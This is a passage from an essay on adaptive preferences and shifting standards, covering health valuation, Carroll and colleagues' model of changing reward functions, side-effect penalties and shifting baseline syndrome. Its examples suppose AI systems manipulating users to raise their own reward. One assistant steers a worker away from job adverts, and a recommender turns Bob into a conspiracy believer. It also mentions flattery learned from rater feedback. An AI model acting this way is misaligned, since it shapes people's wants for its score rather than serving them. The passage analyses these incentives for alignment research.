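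Begon concludes that the term "adaptive preference" has been used for two different faults. A preference can be a bad guide to the person's own interests, so that they would be better off giving it up and getting what they had stopped wanting. A preference can also be sensible but a bad guide to what the person is owed. The widows' acceptance of poor health may well have been sensible, but it was not a reason to treat the widowers first.

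If the laundry worker has debts and the hotel is the only employer in town, learning to shrug off the screaming may be the best thing she can do for herself, but the hotel still owes her the overtime. Her score of 7 may be good evidence of how well she is coping, but it doesn't show that the hotel is treating her acceptably. An employer who used the score to show that staff were happy with their conditions would be making the mistake Sen warned about.

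### Patients and the public

Health services face the same dispute when they decide which treatments to fund. Many measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life multiplied by a rating of their quality, from 0 for being dead to 1 for full health. Patients generally rate life with their condition higher than healthy people do when they imagine it, so the calculated benefit of a treatment depends on whose ratings are used.

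Suppose the public rates life with some condition at 0.6, while patients who have it rate it at 0.8. For the same money, a health service can either cure one patient, who then lives ten years in full health, or keep another alive with the condition for five extra years.

| Quality-adjusted years gained | Public's rating (0.6) | Patients' rating (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Curing one patient for ten years | 4 | 2 |
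| Five extra years of life with the condition | 3 | 4 |

When patients rate their lives higher than the public does, using their ratings instead of the public's weakens the case for curing their condition but strengthens the case for keeping them alive. Barnes told a reader that she had debates about scarce resources in mind when she objected to philosophers calling disabled lives less valuable. Patients' ratings give some protection against that claim, but they could also make it harder to get money for treatment.

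In *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) noted that Britain based its decisions about new drugs on the public's answers, which they think are partly mistaken. They asked patients with diabetes or emphysema, and healthy people, to rate these illnesses along with 26 other circumstances, from dandruff to quadriplegia. The patients rated their own illness higher than healthy people did but rated everything else in the same way, so a different use of the scale doesn't explain the gap. In another study, electronic organisers prompted people at random times for a week to report their mood. Dialysis patients' moods were only slightly worse than healthy people's.

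### When feelings and choices disagree

Asking patients instead of the public doesn't settle the matter, because patients give different answers to different questions. In one of Loewenstein and Ubel's projects, people with a colostomy, whose bowel empties into a bag, reported moods similar to other people's. The researchers then asked how much time they would give up, if they had ten years to live, to have a normal bowel again. The median answer was 18 months, or 15%. In an earlier study, many dialysis patients said they would give up more than half of their remaining life to have working kidneys.

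Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, call the feeling "experienced utility" and the preference "decision utility". Kahneman argued for basing policy on the feeling. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, distrust the preference because people underestimate how far they will adapt and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. For example, a patient who has just been asked about colostomies may offer to give up more of their remaining life to live without one than the daily misery it causes would justify.

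Loewenstein and Ubel tested the first of these reasons. They asked people to recall good and bad events from their lives and consider whether their feelings about them had faded faster than expected. Afterward, people gave higher ratings to life with paraplegia or an amputated lower leg. But the exercise did not significantly change how much life they would give up, or how great a risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability. So underestimating adaptation doesn't explain the trades. The second reason might, because people answering the trade question still focus entirely on the disability.

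Loewenstein and Ubel's simpler explanation is that people care about more than their moods. People with kidney failure may mind the limits on what they can do even on days when they feel fine. A wine expert gets less pleasure from an ordinary bottle than a beginner does, yet few experts would want to lose their expertise. In another experiment, participants were willing to give up a median of 8.3 months of healthy life for a better final month, with less pain, more control and more support for their family. No sum of feelings over a single month could be worth that much. Loewenstein and Ubel point out that if mood were the only measure, a government could treat a rise in paraplegia as almost harmless.

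But people's choices are also a poor guide on their own. Ubel and colleagues asked people to choose between two hypothetical operations for colon cancer. Both cured 80% of patients without complications. The other 20% all died with the first operation, while with the second, 16% died and 4% survived with a complication such as a colostomy or chronic diarrhoea. More than 90% of people preferred each complication to death, but most still chose the first operation. A health service that followed this choice would let four more patients in every hundred die to spare them complications that most people consider better than death.

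Loewenstein and Ubel therefore want informed people to choose. For public spending, they suggest gathering a random group of citizens, telling them how people with each condition feel from day to day, and letting them weigh that against whatever else they value. They admit that this is difficult, because the order in which people hear about risks and benefits affects their decisions, and nobody has found a way to show a healthy person what life with a colostomy is like after getting used to it.

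An assistant could take the same approach with the carpenter. In the first month, it could truthfully tell him that most people in his position come to feel much better than they expect. If a treatment for his injury became available five years later, the assistant shouldn't assume from his 7 that he wouldn't want it. Like the colostomy patients, he could be content and still be willing to give up a good deal to be rid of the condition.

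### Whether getting used to something can be a mistake

The carpenter's legs are no better than when he was in despair, so it can seem that either his despair or his contentment must have been an error. Gregory (2026), in *Take in Your Hen*, asks whether adaptation always involves such an error. His question is about fittingness, or whether an emotion suits its object, as fear suits danger. An emotion can be useful without being fitting, as when amusement at a boss's bad joke helps someone's career.

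Gregory objects to the rule that people should be happy in proportion to how good their circumstances are, because goodness, unlike happiness, has no upper limit. Any actual life is a vanishingly small fraction of the best possible one, so under this rule nobody should ever be happy. A fixed cut-off for complete happiness doesn't help much. If it is set at paradise, almost no one alive should feel more than slightly happy. If it is set at the life of a fourteenth-century labourer, most people today should be close to ecstatic all the time and barely react to events.

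Gregory concludes that the standard has to move with a person's circumstances, so the carpenter can have been right both times. Clean water might merit 80% of full happiness for someone who has just got it and 55% once it is commonplace. Likewise, arthritis merits sadness for a while, but someone who stayed as sad as possible about it could not become any sadder at worse news.

The argument has limits, most of which Gregory states himself. He defends only some adaptation, and doesn't say exactly how fast it should happen. He also assumes that happiness can be fitting or unfitting. Anyone who thinks happiness is more like a headache, which can't be either, will deny this. And arthritis remains bad after a person stops being sad about it, so even fitting contentment is no reason to stop looking for a cure.

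He also leaves open what should change the standard, and whether the laundry worker's calm is fitting depends on the answer. Perhaps people should respond only to what is new or was recently unlikely. In that case her calm is fitting, because she has heard the screaming every day for a year. Or perhaps people should compare their lives with nearby possibilities. Then her calm is unfitting if there is a decent job a bus ride away, but the carpenter's is fitting, because the life in which he never fell becomes more remote each year. The second view matches most people's reactions to the two cases, which counts in its favour.

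### What separates the two assistants

The carpenter won't regain the use of his legs, but the laundry worker could leave, complain or claim her overtime. That is the clearest difference between them, though few conditions are wholly fixed or wholly open to change. The carpenter, for example, may be able to get a ramp built. One care-home resident in a study by Klausen and colleagues said that a mobility scooter had saved his life, because he could visit his old friends in town again. An assistant that had taught him to be content indoors might have received the same rating. An assistant can also make a condition harder to change. Each month that the laundry worker doesn't look at job adverts, she becomes less likely to leave, and the assistant can't then use her poor prospects to justify helping her accept the job.

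It also matters whether people would approve of what the assistant did if they understood it. The carpenter would probably be grateful after reading the whole year of conversations. The laundry worker might be appalled to learn that her assistant steered her away from the adverts because she gave lower ratings on days when she had read them. But after a year she might instead approve, because she has adapted. Her approval would be better evidence if she had also given it at the start, and if she knew what other jobs were available and how people felt after leaving ones like hers.

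Finally, someone other than the user may gain from the user's contentment. If the hotel provides the assistant, the hotel keeps a worker who doesn't ask for her overtime, and the developer gets a higher rating. The carpenter benefits most from his own recovery, although an insurer might save money if he stopped asking for an adapted van. A gain for someone else doesn't prove that anything is wrong. The care staff whom Klausen and colleagues observed drew residents' attention to the nice weather and the coming holidays, which presumably made their own shifts easier too. Suspicion is more justified when the party that gains could also fix the problem, as the hotel could by disciplining the manager.

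These considerations can conflict. Suppose the laundry worker has to stay for three more months to finish a training course that will get her a better job. She wants help getting through those months, but helping her will also benefit the hotel. It would be cruel to refuse her for that reason. The assistant can help her sleep, stop replaying the manager's insults at night, and keep a record of her unpaid hours. It should not try to talk her out of believing that the hotel owes her for those hours.

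## Choosing the baseline the system is scored against

The laundry worker's assistant looks harmless if the company compares her life with what she has come to expect, but harmful if the comparison is with the job she might have had. Its score also depends on whose standard the company uses to judge the difference.

Suppose a user saw friends five evenings a week before getting an AI assistant that turned out to be good company. Three years later, the user sees friends on one evening a week. Similar people without the assistant see friends on four, because some of them have had children or moved away. Before launch, the company had decided to treat anything below two evenings as a problem, however satisfied the user was. The user's life satisfaction was 7 at the start and is still 7.

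| Baseline | Evenings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The user's life at the start | 5 | −4 |
| What the user now takes as normal | 1 | 0 |
| The lives of similar people without the assistant | 4 | −3 |
| A fixed floor | 2 | −1 |

The company could also wait and score the system against the standard the user ends up with. If the user stays content with one evening, the score is again 0.

The difference between −4 and −3 is the one evening the user would probably have lost anyway. None of these scores shows that the user is worse off, since they may have swapped dull evenings for writing a novel. Someone has to judge whether the change was good, and the user might have judged it very differently at the start than they would now.

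### A model in which people's standards can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem through the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. The assistant can't obey both requests. If its training rewarded her future satisfaction, it could also soothe her worries about her health until she enjoyed the fast food without guilt.

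Their formal model extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. In the standard version, each action moves the world from one state to another, and a single fixed reward function scores the move. The extended version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible standards of the person
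- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads to state s′ and standard θ′, given that the world is in state s and the person has standard θ
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person with standard θ gives to that move

Here θ covers everything in the person's mind that affects their judgement, including beliefs, moods and preferences. In practice, R_θ is whatever a reward-learning method would infer from the person at that time, so rescaling could also look like a new standard.

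In their main example, a recommender can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob gives 10 points to each step without conspiracy theories and −100 to each step with them. One exposure makes him a believer. As a believer, he gives 100 points to each step with conspiracy theories and −100 to each step without. If each step counts as Bob rates it at the time, the totals are:

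| Number of steps | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over three steps or more, the recommender does better by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he was strongly against it beforehand.

Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers, in which an AI trainer nudges Diana to work out when she is tired. She dislikes the nudge, but once she has more energy, she wants to be nudged even when she is tired. Many people would approve of the trainer but not of the recommender. No formula that uses only the states, actions and rewards can treat the two differently, so a designer needs information from outside the model to do so.

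### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which standard is used to judge each step. In the table, R(θ, t) is the reward under standard θ for what happens at step t. The person's standard is θ(0) at the start, θ(t) at step t and θ(H) at the end, and Σ is a sum over all steps. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total.

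| Objective | What the system maximises | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(θ(t), t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards moving people to standards that give higher scores |
| Final reward | Σ R(θ(H), t) | People judge best in hindsight | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ(0), t) | The system should gain nothing by changing standards | Locks people in, and can make their later selves miserable |
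| Natural shifts reward | Σ over t and θ of P(θ(t) = θ without the system) × R(θ, t) | Standards should develop as they would have anyway | Gives up on helping people develop better standards than that, and can still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(θ(t), t), using only policies that leave the development of standards unchanged | Rules out influence | Often permits little except doing nothing |
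| Myopic reward | R(θ(t), t) for the current step only | Hides the future benefits of influence from the system | Some influence pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(θ*, t), where the designer chooses θ* | One standard may be the correct one | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: the policy must be at least as good as inaction by every standard | No version of the person should lose because the system exists | Often permits only inaction |

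Several common training methods roughly resemble one of these. A recommender that maximizes clicks over time uses something like real-time reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a chatbot's response after reading it, which is close to final reward. That may help explain why chatbots flatter users, since anything that wins the rater over raises the response's score. A company that trains a reward model once and then optimizes it for years uses the initial standard.

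Real-time reward can lead a system to act against a preference that never changes. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person at first gives 5 points to a step in which the system does nothing and 0 to a step in which it influences them. After being influenced, they give the same steps 25 and 20. Both versions of the person would rather be left alone, but a system that adds up the points will influence them, because 20 is more than 5. Adding the points makes sense only if a point means the same to both versions. If the influence only taught the person to use higher numbers, the system would gain 15 points a step from the change in scale.

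Final reward is even easier to exploit. In Bob's case, a single exposure to conspiracy theories is enough, because it changes him into someone who gives that exposure 100 points.

Natural shifts reward would score the user's one evening against the standard they would have developed without the assistant, perhaps that four evenings are about right. This lets the standard change with events such as having children or moving house. But the assistant would get no credit for helping a recluse come to enjoy company, because the recluse would not have valued company without the assistant.

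A privileged standard could be an idealized one, such as what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed as a target in 2004. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could learn such a standard, because nobody can put a person in that state of mind or correct for every bias in their answers. A floor of two evenings is much cruder, but a company can at least check whether a user is below it.

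### How the initial standard locks people in

Scoring the system against a user's original preferences prevents it from raising its score by changing the standard, but can also reward it for keeping the user from changing. If a user, Bob, is already a conspiracy theorist when the company learns his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest, the system scores highest by drawing him back in. Retraining the reward model may not help, because Bob will still want conspiracy theories when the company asks him again.

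Carroll and colleagues find the same incentive in a cooperative cooking game with one human and one AI player. Suppose the human likes delivering plates and doesn't care for handling onions, but comes to enjoy whatever they do more of. An AI partner that serves the human's initial preference would gain by stopping them from ever putting an onion in a pot, in case they started to like it, even when adding the onion would raise the team's score.

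Serving a person's initial standard can also lead them to abandon it. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will urge him to write. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and rates his life at −10 points at every step. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it counts only his earlier opinion.

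Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, extend the concern to a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. In their model, the best values to hold change with the times. People learn from their surroundings, but each assistant pulls its user towards a running average of the values that user has held. If conditions change at a steady speed v, and friends' influence on each other is left out, users end up behind by:

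lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture of the user, and w is how fast people learn from their surroundings. With the simulations' default values (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), users are 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant has no pull. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces the lag to 24 steps.

The gap between users' values and the assistant's model of them does not depend on α. A company that checked only whether the assistant matched its users would therefore get the same result whether or not the assistant was holding users back.

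The harm from anchoring follows from the model's assumptions. Tomašev and colleagues define the values that suit current conditions as the best ones, and the assistant's only influence is a pull towards the past. Faster updating has no drawback in the model because the assistant isn't optimizing a score and so has no incentive to influence people.

### Why changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem

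Carroll and colleagues prove that the best way to maximize real-time reward can be to change the person's standard, if the horizon (the number of steps over which the system adds up its reward) is long enough. The proof assumes that the person has two possible standards, that the system's actions have predictable effects, and that a person who moves to the new standard can't go back. It also assumes that the system can then earn a higher average reward per step than it ever could under the old standard. Any reward lost in changing the person is lost only once, so over enough steps the higher average makes up for it.

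Suppose an assistant earns 7 points a week if it leaves a user as they are. It could instead spend ten weeks talking down the value of seeing friends, earning only 5 points a week while the user objects, and earn 7.1 a week after that. It loses 20 points in those ten weeks and needs another 200 weeks to make them up, so this strategy lowers its total score over one year but raises it over five.

The theorem is about the best possible policy, which training may not find. It also covers good influence, such as teaching someone to enjoy music.

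A shorter horizon prevents some kinds of influence, because the system has too few steps to carry them out or make up for what it loses by doing so. But other kinds raise its score immediately, as lowering expectations did within a single session of the paperwork assistant. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system with a horizon of one step chooses clickbait, which gets a click now but makes users trust later recommendations less. A longer horizon prevents this, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also make it worthwhile to get users addicted, which takes more time.

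Neither a shorter nor a longer planning horizon is always safer. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence is the best policy whenever the number of steps is odd, but never when it is even.

A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. A recommender may choose one video at a time but rank the options by how long it expects the user to keep watching afterwards. Each round of retraining then improves the whole sequence of videos. If its predictions are accurate enough, the recommender ends up with the same policy as a system that plans the entire session.

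### Requiring every standard to agree

ParetoUD avoids choosing between a person's standards. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π, as judged by standard θ. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

Among the policies that pass, the system must choose a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no alternative is better by one standard and at least as good by all the others.

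The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they chose. But Taylor the cook, Taylor the teacher and the undecided Taylor all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so an assistant may encourage either career.

In most of the other examples, the system is allowed to do little. The trainer may not nudge Diana, because tired Diana objects. The assistant that left its user with one evening fails because the user at the start would have preferred the four evenings they would have had without it. But an assistant that arranged a fifth evening might also fail, if a user who had got used to one evening would hate the idea. Θ includes every standard the person could reach under any policy, so even a version of the user that only manipulation could produce has a veto.

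*Constructive Alignment* objects that this rule would often recommend inaction in practice. It overstates the point by claiming that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. Inaction always passes the first test, but in Taylor's case it fails the second, because both careers are better than inaction by every standard.

Its alternative is an influence budget. The designer chooses a reference policy and estimates how far people's preferences under the AI system differ from what they would be under that policy. The budget limits the gap at each step and the sum of the gaps over time. The reference policy could be inaction or, for a teaching system, a human tutor, who also changes what pupils care about. *Constructive Alignment* argues that a no-intervention baseline is insufficient when people's existing preferences involve serious harm, as in addiction, where protecting someone's agency may require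 intervening.

That is a reasonable objection to using inaction everywhere, but the budget also has problems. Because the budget adds up the gaps over time, a lasting change keeps using it up. If a user who would have wanted four evenings comes to want five, the total rises by 12 evening-months every year, so even a welcome change eventually exceeds any fixed limit. *Constructive Alignment* describes the limit at each step as a limit on speed, but the formula restricts only the size of the gap, so a system could use the full allowance in a single step. The paper also doesn't specify how to measure the gap or how large the budget should be.

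### The same choice in research on side effects

Researchers had already compared baselines for a simpler problem, which was how to stop an AI agent from breaking things on the way to its goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

reward for the task − β × d(current state, baseline state)

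The function d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Three baselines were tested in small grid worlds.

With a starting-state baseline, the agent compares the world with how it was at the beginning. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so with two of the three types of distance measure, the agent took the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. Similarly, an assistant penalized for any departure from five evenings out would keep urging a user to go out after the birth of a child.

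An inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. Using this baseline prevents interference, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. In another grid world, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt that would otherwise carry it to destruction. Because the vase is broken in the inaction baseline, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its points. Five of the eight versions of the penalty clearly led to this behaviour, called offsetting. An assistant might likewise earn its reward for helping a lonely user make friends and then let the friendships lapse, because the user would have been lonely without its help.

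A stepwise inaction baseline is recalculated at each step as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change, so it has no reason to undo a good one. None of the penalties with this baseline led to interference or offsetting. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt, Krakovna and colleagues also had to simulate what would happen next if the agent did nothing more.

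Stepwise inaction fails when doing nothing would be disastrous. When an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, if an assistant now arranges a user's whole social life, switching it off this week might leave them with no evenings out, so their one evening scores +1. A penalty should have applied when the assistant caused the earlier losses, but three evenings lost over three years is only about 0.02 evenings a week, which the company would be unlikely to notice.

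### Whether any self has the authority to judge

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula can settle which standard should count, and they draw on an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines that when he was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. If he no longer cares about poetry, it is hard to believe that he should write poems for the sake of his younger self. Yet someone who ignores what they will want in the future seems foolish, and it isn't obvious why future desires should count so much more than past ones.

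*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves and proposes choosing by a weighted average of their values, so that no single self has the final say. Pettigrew wrote the book after a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child, as he explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*. His current values might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting.

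Suppose that before using the assistant, the user rated a life with one evening 3 out of 10 and a life with four evenings 8. The user now rates them 7 and 6. If the earlier and current ratings are weighted equally, the life with four evenings averages 7 and the life with one evening averages 5. The life with one evening scores higher only if the current ratings get more than five-sixths of the weight.

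The calculation makes the disagreement explicit, but someone still has to choose the weights, and the scores have to be comparable between the two selves. A system could also score well by creating future selves who approve of it, unless those selves get less weight.

Pettigrew considers a related problem with nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. One test of a nudge is whether the person nudged judges it legitimate. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein worried that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values, as the laundry worker might after a year with her assistant. Pettigrew looks for a better test that accounts for the different values a person holds at different times.

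In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) gives much less authority to selves who never lead the life in question. He considers someone who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. He counts how a person feels about a life while leading it, and treats how they would have felt about a life they never led as irrelevant.

If satisfaction is a fair measure of how people feel about their lives, the company should then ask how satisfied the similar people with four evenings are. If they also report a 7, the user has lost nothing by this test, even if their earlier self would have dreaded seeing friends so rarely. If they report an 8, the user is a point worse off. This test avoids choosing between past and present selves but, like hedonism, treats contentment the same regardless of how it came about.

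Bykvist argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that changing preferences threaten to make a theory of wellbeing incoherent if it holds both that preferences determine what is better for a person and that desires determine what is good for them. Suppose a married person desires married life with a strength of 5 and single life with a strength of 8, but would have desired single life with a strength of only 1 if they had stayed single. Marriage is better for them, by 5 to 1, if we compare how strongly they would desire each life while living it, but single life is better according to the preference they have while married.

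These arguments are mostly about how people should choose for themselves. A company has less right to decide that a user's new standard should count, because it may profit from the change and the user may never have agreed to it. The company should therefore give little weight to standards its own system produced, unless the user asked for the change beforehand, as people do when they hire a tutor or a therapist.

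### Which baseline suits which use

No single baseline serves every purpose, and some need data that the company can't collect later.

| Baseline | Suitable use | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Showing users how their lives have changed, or keeping a commitment such as Alice's | Circumstances and preferences before first use |
| Each moment | Finding faults and choosing between responses in a session | Ordinary ratings |
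| End | Judging a course or therapy that people chose in order to change | Follow-up for months or years, including people who leave |
| Without the system | Estimating what the system caused | A comparison group, ideally random, that lasts as long as the effect takes to appear |
| Fixed floor | Triggering a human review | Regular measures of circumstances, and a defensible reason for the level |
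| Agreement of all standards | Approving deliberate attempts to change what people want | The judgements of people with each possible standard, and how the system moves people between them |

For the user with one evening, comparing them with similar people is the best way to estimate the assistant's effect. The floor gives the company a reason to investigate even if it can't work out what caused the change. The user's rating of 7 helps the company interpret what it finds, but shouldn't stop it from investigating.

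Using a comparison group requires many people. Suppose the number of evenings varies between people with a standard deviation of 2. For an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of half an evening, the company needs about 250 people in each group at the end of the study. If half of them drop out over three years, it has to start with about 500 in each. Even then, the company can estimate only the average loss, not the loss to any particular user.

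Agreement needs far more data. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning each standard from people who already hold it. This assumes that people in the same state of mind judge alike and change in the same way. For the assistant, that means interviewing people who love going out, people who have stopped, and many in between, and then following how they change. Each person needs several interviews, because a different answer next month may be only noise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues for measuring moral preferences repeatedly, which can reveal whether and how they change.

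Even a large random comparison group can give the wrong baseline once a product is widespread. If most people in a town have the assistant, those without it have fewer friends who want to go out. Their average might fall from four evenings out to two, and the user's score would improve from −3 to −1 even though nothing in the user's life had changed. The company would then need to compare the user with people in towns where hardly anyone has the assistant, or with records from before the assistant launched.

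## Standards that shift between generations

The user whose evenings with friends fell from five a week to one can remember having five. Suppose that user has a daughter who grows up in a town where almost everyone has an assistant and sees friends about once a week. At twenty, she rates her life at 7. She hasn't adapted, because her circumstances never changed, and she uses the scale the same way her friends do. Her rating is honest, but it can't reflect the loss of four evenings a week with friends, because she never had them.

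Hedonic adaptation happens within one person's life, so a researcher who asks early enough can record how a change felt. As generations replace one another, conditions can get much worse even while each person's satisfaction stays level for life. No one experiences the whole loss, so no one reports it, and surveying more people won't reveal it. Gains can go unreported for the same reason. For example, people born after smallpox was eradicated don't mention its absence when interviewers ask how satisfied they are.

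### A tenth at a time

Pauly described how fisheries experts take the stocks of their early careers as normal. He thought they could help correct this by using old anecdotes, such as a Danish fisherman's complaint in the 1920s that bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his mackerel nets. In a later article for The Solutions Journal, he extended the idea of shifting baselines from fisheries to society.

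Suppose a fish stock shrinks by 10% in every generation. After n generations, 0.9^n of it remains.

| Generation | Stock at the start | Stock at the end | Loss it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 90 | 10% |
| Second | 90 | 81 | 10% |
| Third | 81 | 73 | 10% |
| Fourth | 73 | 66 | 10% |
| Fifth | 66 | 59 | 10% |

After five generations, 59% of the stock is left, though no generation saw it fall by more than a tenth. Suppose a ministry must close the fishery if the stock falls 20% below its level when the current officials started work. The ministry will never close it, even after the stock falls below half its original level in the seventh generation. If the first officials had written down their figure of 100 and their successors had used it, the fishery would have closed in the third generation.

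Generations of raters are much shorter. If 30% of the people who rate the paperwork assistant leave each year, only 49% of the original group remain after two years and 17% after five. Within a few years, most raters could then miss a gradual decline in the quality of the assistant's explanations, even if nobody's memory failed.

### Evidence that younger people expect less

*Evidence for Shifting Baseline Syndrome in Conservation* (Papworth et al., 2009) sets two conditions for identifying the syndrome. The environment must have changed, and people's perceptions must differ with age or experience in a way that matches the change. Without the first condition, researchers could mistake older people's nostalgia for accurate memory, since the abundance they remember may never have existed.

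They also distinguish generational forgetting, in which younger people never learn what earlier conditions were like, from personal forgetting, in which people who lived through a change come to believe things were always this way. The daughter is an example of generational forgetting. Her parent would be an example of personal forgetting if they insisted they had never gone out much. The parent could correct that belief by reading an old diary, but the daughter has no diary of her own from that time.

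Most of the early evidence comes from fishing. Soga and Gaston, in *Shifting baseline syndrome*, describe a study in the upper Gulf of California, where fishery resources had fallen by at least 60% in fifty years. Younger fishers named about a quarter as many depleted species and fishing sites as older fishers. Papworth and colleagues found that younger residents of a Yorkshire village were less aware of how the numbers of common birds had changed over twenty years.

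Children can also see a polluted environment as normal. Peter Kahn and Batya Friedman interviewed 72 children from a poor Black neighbourhood in Houston for *Environmental Views and Values of Children in an Inner-City Black Community* (1995). The children were aware of environmental problems and cared about nature. But Kahn later reported that many who understood air pollution did not think Houston had any, although it was one of the most polluted cities in the United States. He called this environmental generational amnesia. The interviews fit that idea but can't establish it alone, because they included no adults who had known cleaner air.

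*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) is the broadest test so far, reviewing 73 studies with 77 measures of how people perceive environmental change. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 measures and younger people in nine, while the other 13 were unclear or conflicting. The tendency for older people to hold the higher baseline was strongest for fishing and other uses of natural resources, at 22 of 23 measures, compared with 24 of 31 for climate change.

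The count shows a lot of agreement, but it gives a small effect the same weight as a large one and ignores statistical significance. Fisheries researchers often set out to find age differences, and may not have published when they found none. About 80% of the measures came from people such as farmers and fishers, who are a poor guide to app users. Some studies also asked how much change people had seen, and a sixty-year-old will usually have seen more than a twenty-year-old, even if both have the same idea of a healthy river.

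None of the studies followed people over time, which is the largest gap in the research. A single-year survey that finds higher baselines among older people can't show whether young people will raise theirs as they age, or whether the population's average is falling.

People's baselines may depend less on their age than on when they came to know a place. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, surveyed 1,018 people about a new district of Harbin, in China, where nature had declined and then partly recovered. The number of fish species in the river fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then rose to 64 by 2020. Someone who has known the river since the 1970s has seen it lose a fifth of its species, while someone who arrived in 2000 has seen the number almost double.

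Gao and colleagues compared people's answers with official records and found that knowledge depended on how long ago people had first known the place, not on their age. Most respondents were right about the direction of change, so baselines don't inevitably shift. But people who had lived in the old town or had often visited it knew less about present conditions. One 88-year-old retired engineer, who had worked at the pumping plant there, saw no reason to go back. Similarly, a product's earliest users may remember the first version best but be unable to compare it with the current one because they have stopped using the product.

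### Whether shifted standards affect decisions

A lower baseline matters most if people act on it. In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) asked the public about ten British bird species. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), older participants were more likely to know how house sparrows and tree pipits were declining and to support conserving them. This did not hold for the cuckoo, the third of the most threatened species in the study. Older people might also care more about birds for other reasons.

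Professionals seem less affected by shifting baselines. Jones, Turvey and Papworth interviewed 44 people who manage or monitor birds in England for *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021). Experience had no significant effect on their ideas of a species' current, maximum or target numbers. A sample this small could miss an effect, but the researchers calculated that any effect a larger sample might detect would be too small to matter in practice.

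One plausible reason is that England has good bird records, and professionals use them. In fields without such records, policymakers have little choice but to rely on experience. In their earlier review, Soga and Gaston cite the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, where people have fished since before the 16th century but planners based conservation targets only on present-day data. They also warn of a feedback loop in which people who tolerate a degraded environment have less reason to stop it degrading further.

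### Replacing the people who rate AI systems

People who grew up with AI will gradually replace the raters and users who remember life before it. A developer can then retrain a reward model on the newer group's ratings or keep the old ones, and either policy can go wrong. Retraining adopts the newer group's standards. Keeping the old ratings avoids that, but in the long run it imposes the standards of people who have died, which is lock-in across generations.

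Before the 1840s, surgeons operated on patients who were awake and in agony. An AI medical assistant trained on ratings from that time and never updated would have learned to advise frightened patients to keep still, and to see those who asked for more pain relief as demanding. Ratings from modern patients would correct this, but comparing them with the older ratings could hide the benefit of anaesthesia. If patients in both eras rated an ordinary operation 7, the averages would show no improvement.

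Suppose each generation sees friends 10% less often than the one before. If the first generation sees friends five evenings a week, the sixth sees them about three. Raters from the first generation would notice the loss, but raters from the sixth would call three evenings normal. However, an assistant that kept using the first generation's ratings might pester someone who already enjoys three evenings a week with friends to arrange two more.

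| | Pain relief, which improved | Time with friends, which declined |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the old ratings | Accepts pain that doctors can now prevent | Detects the loss, but may press people to live as their great-grandparents did |
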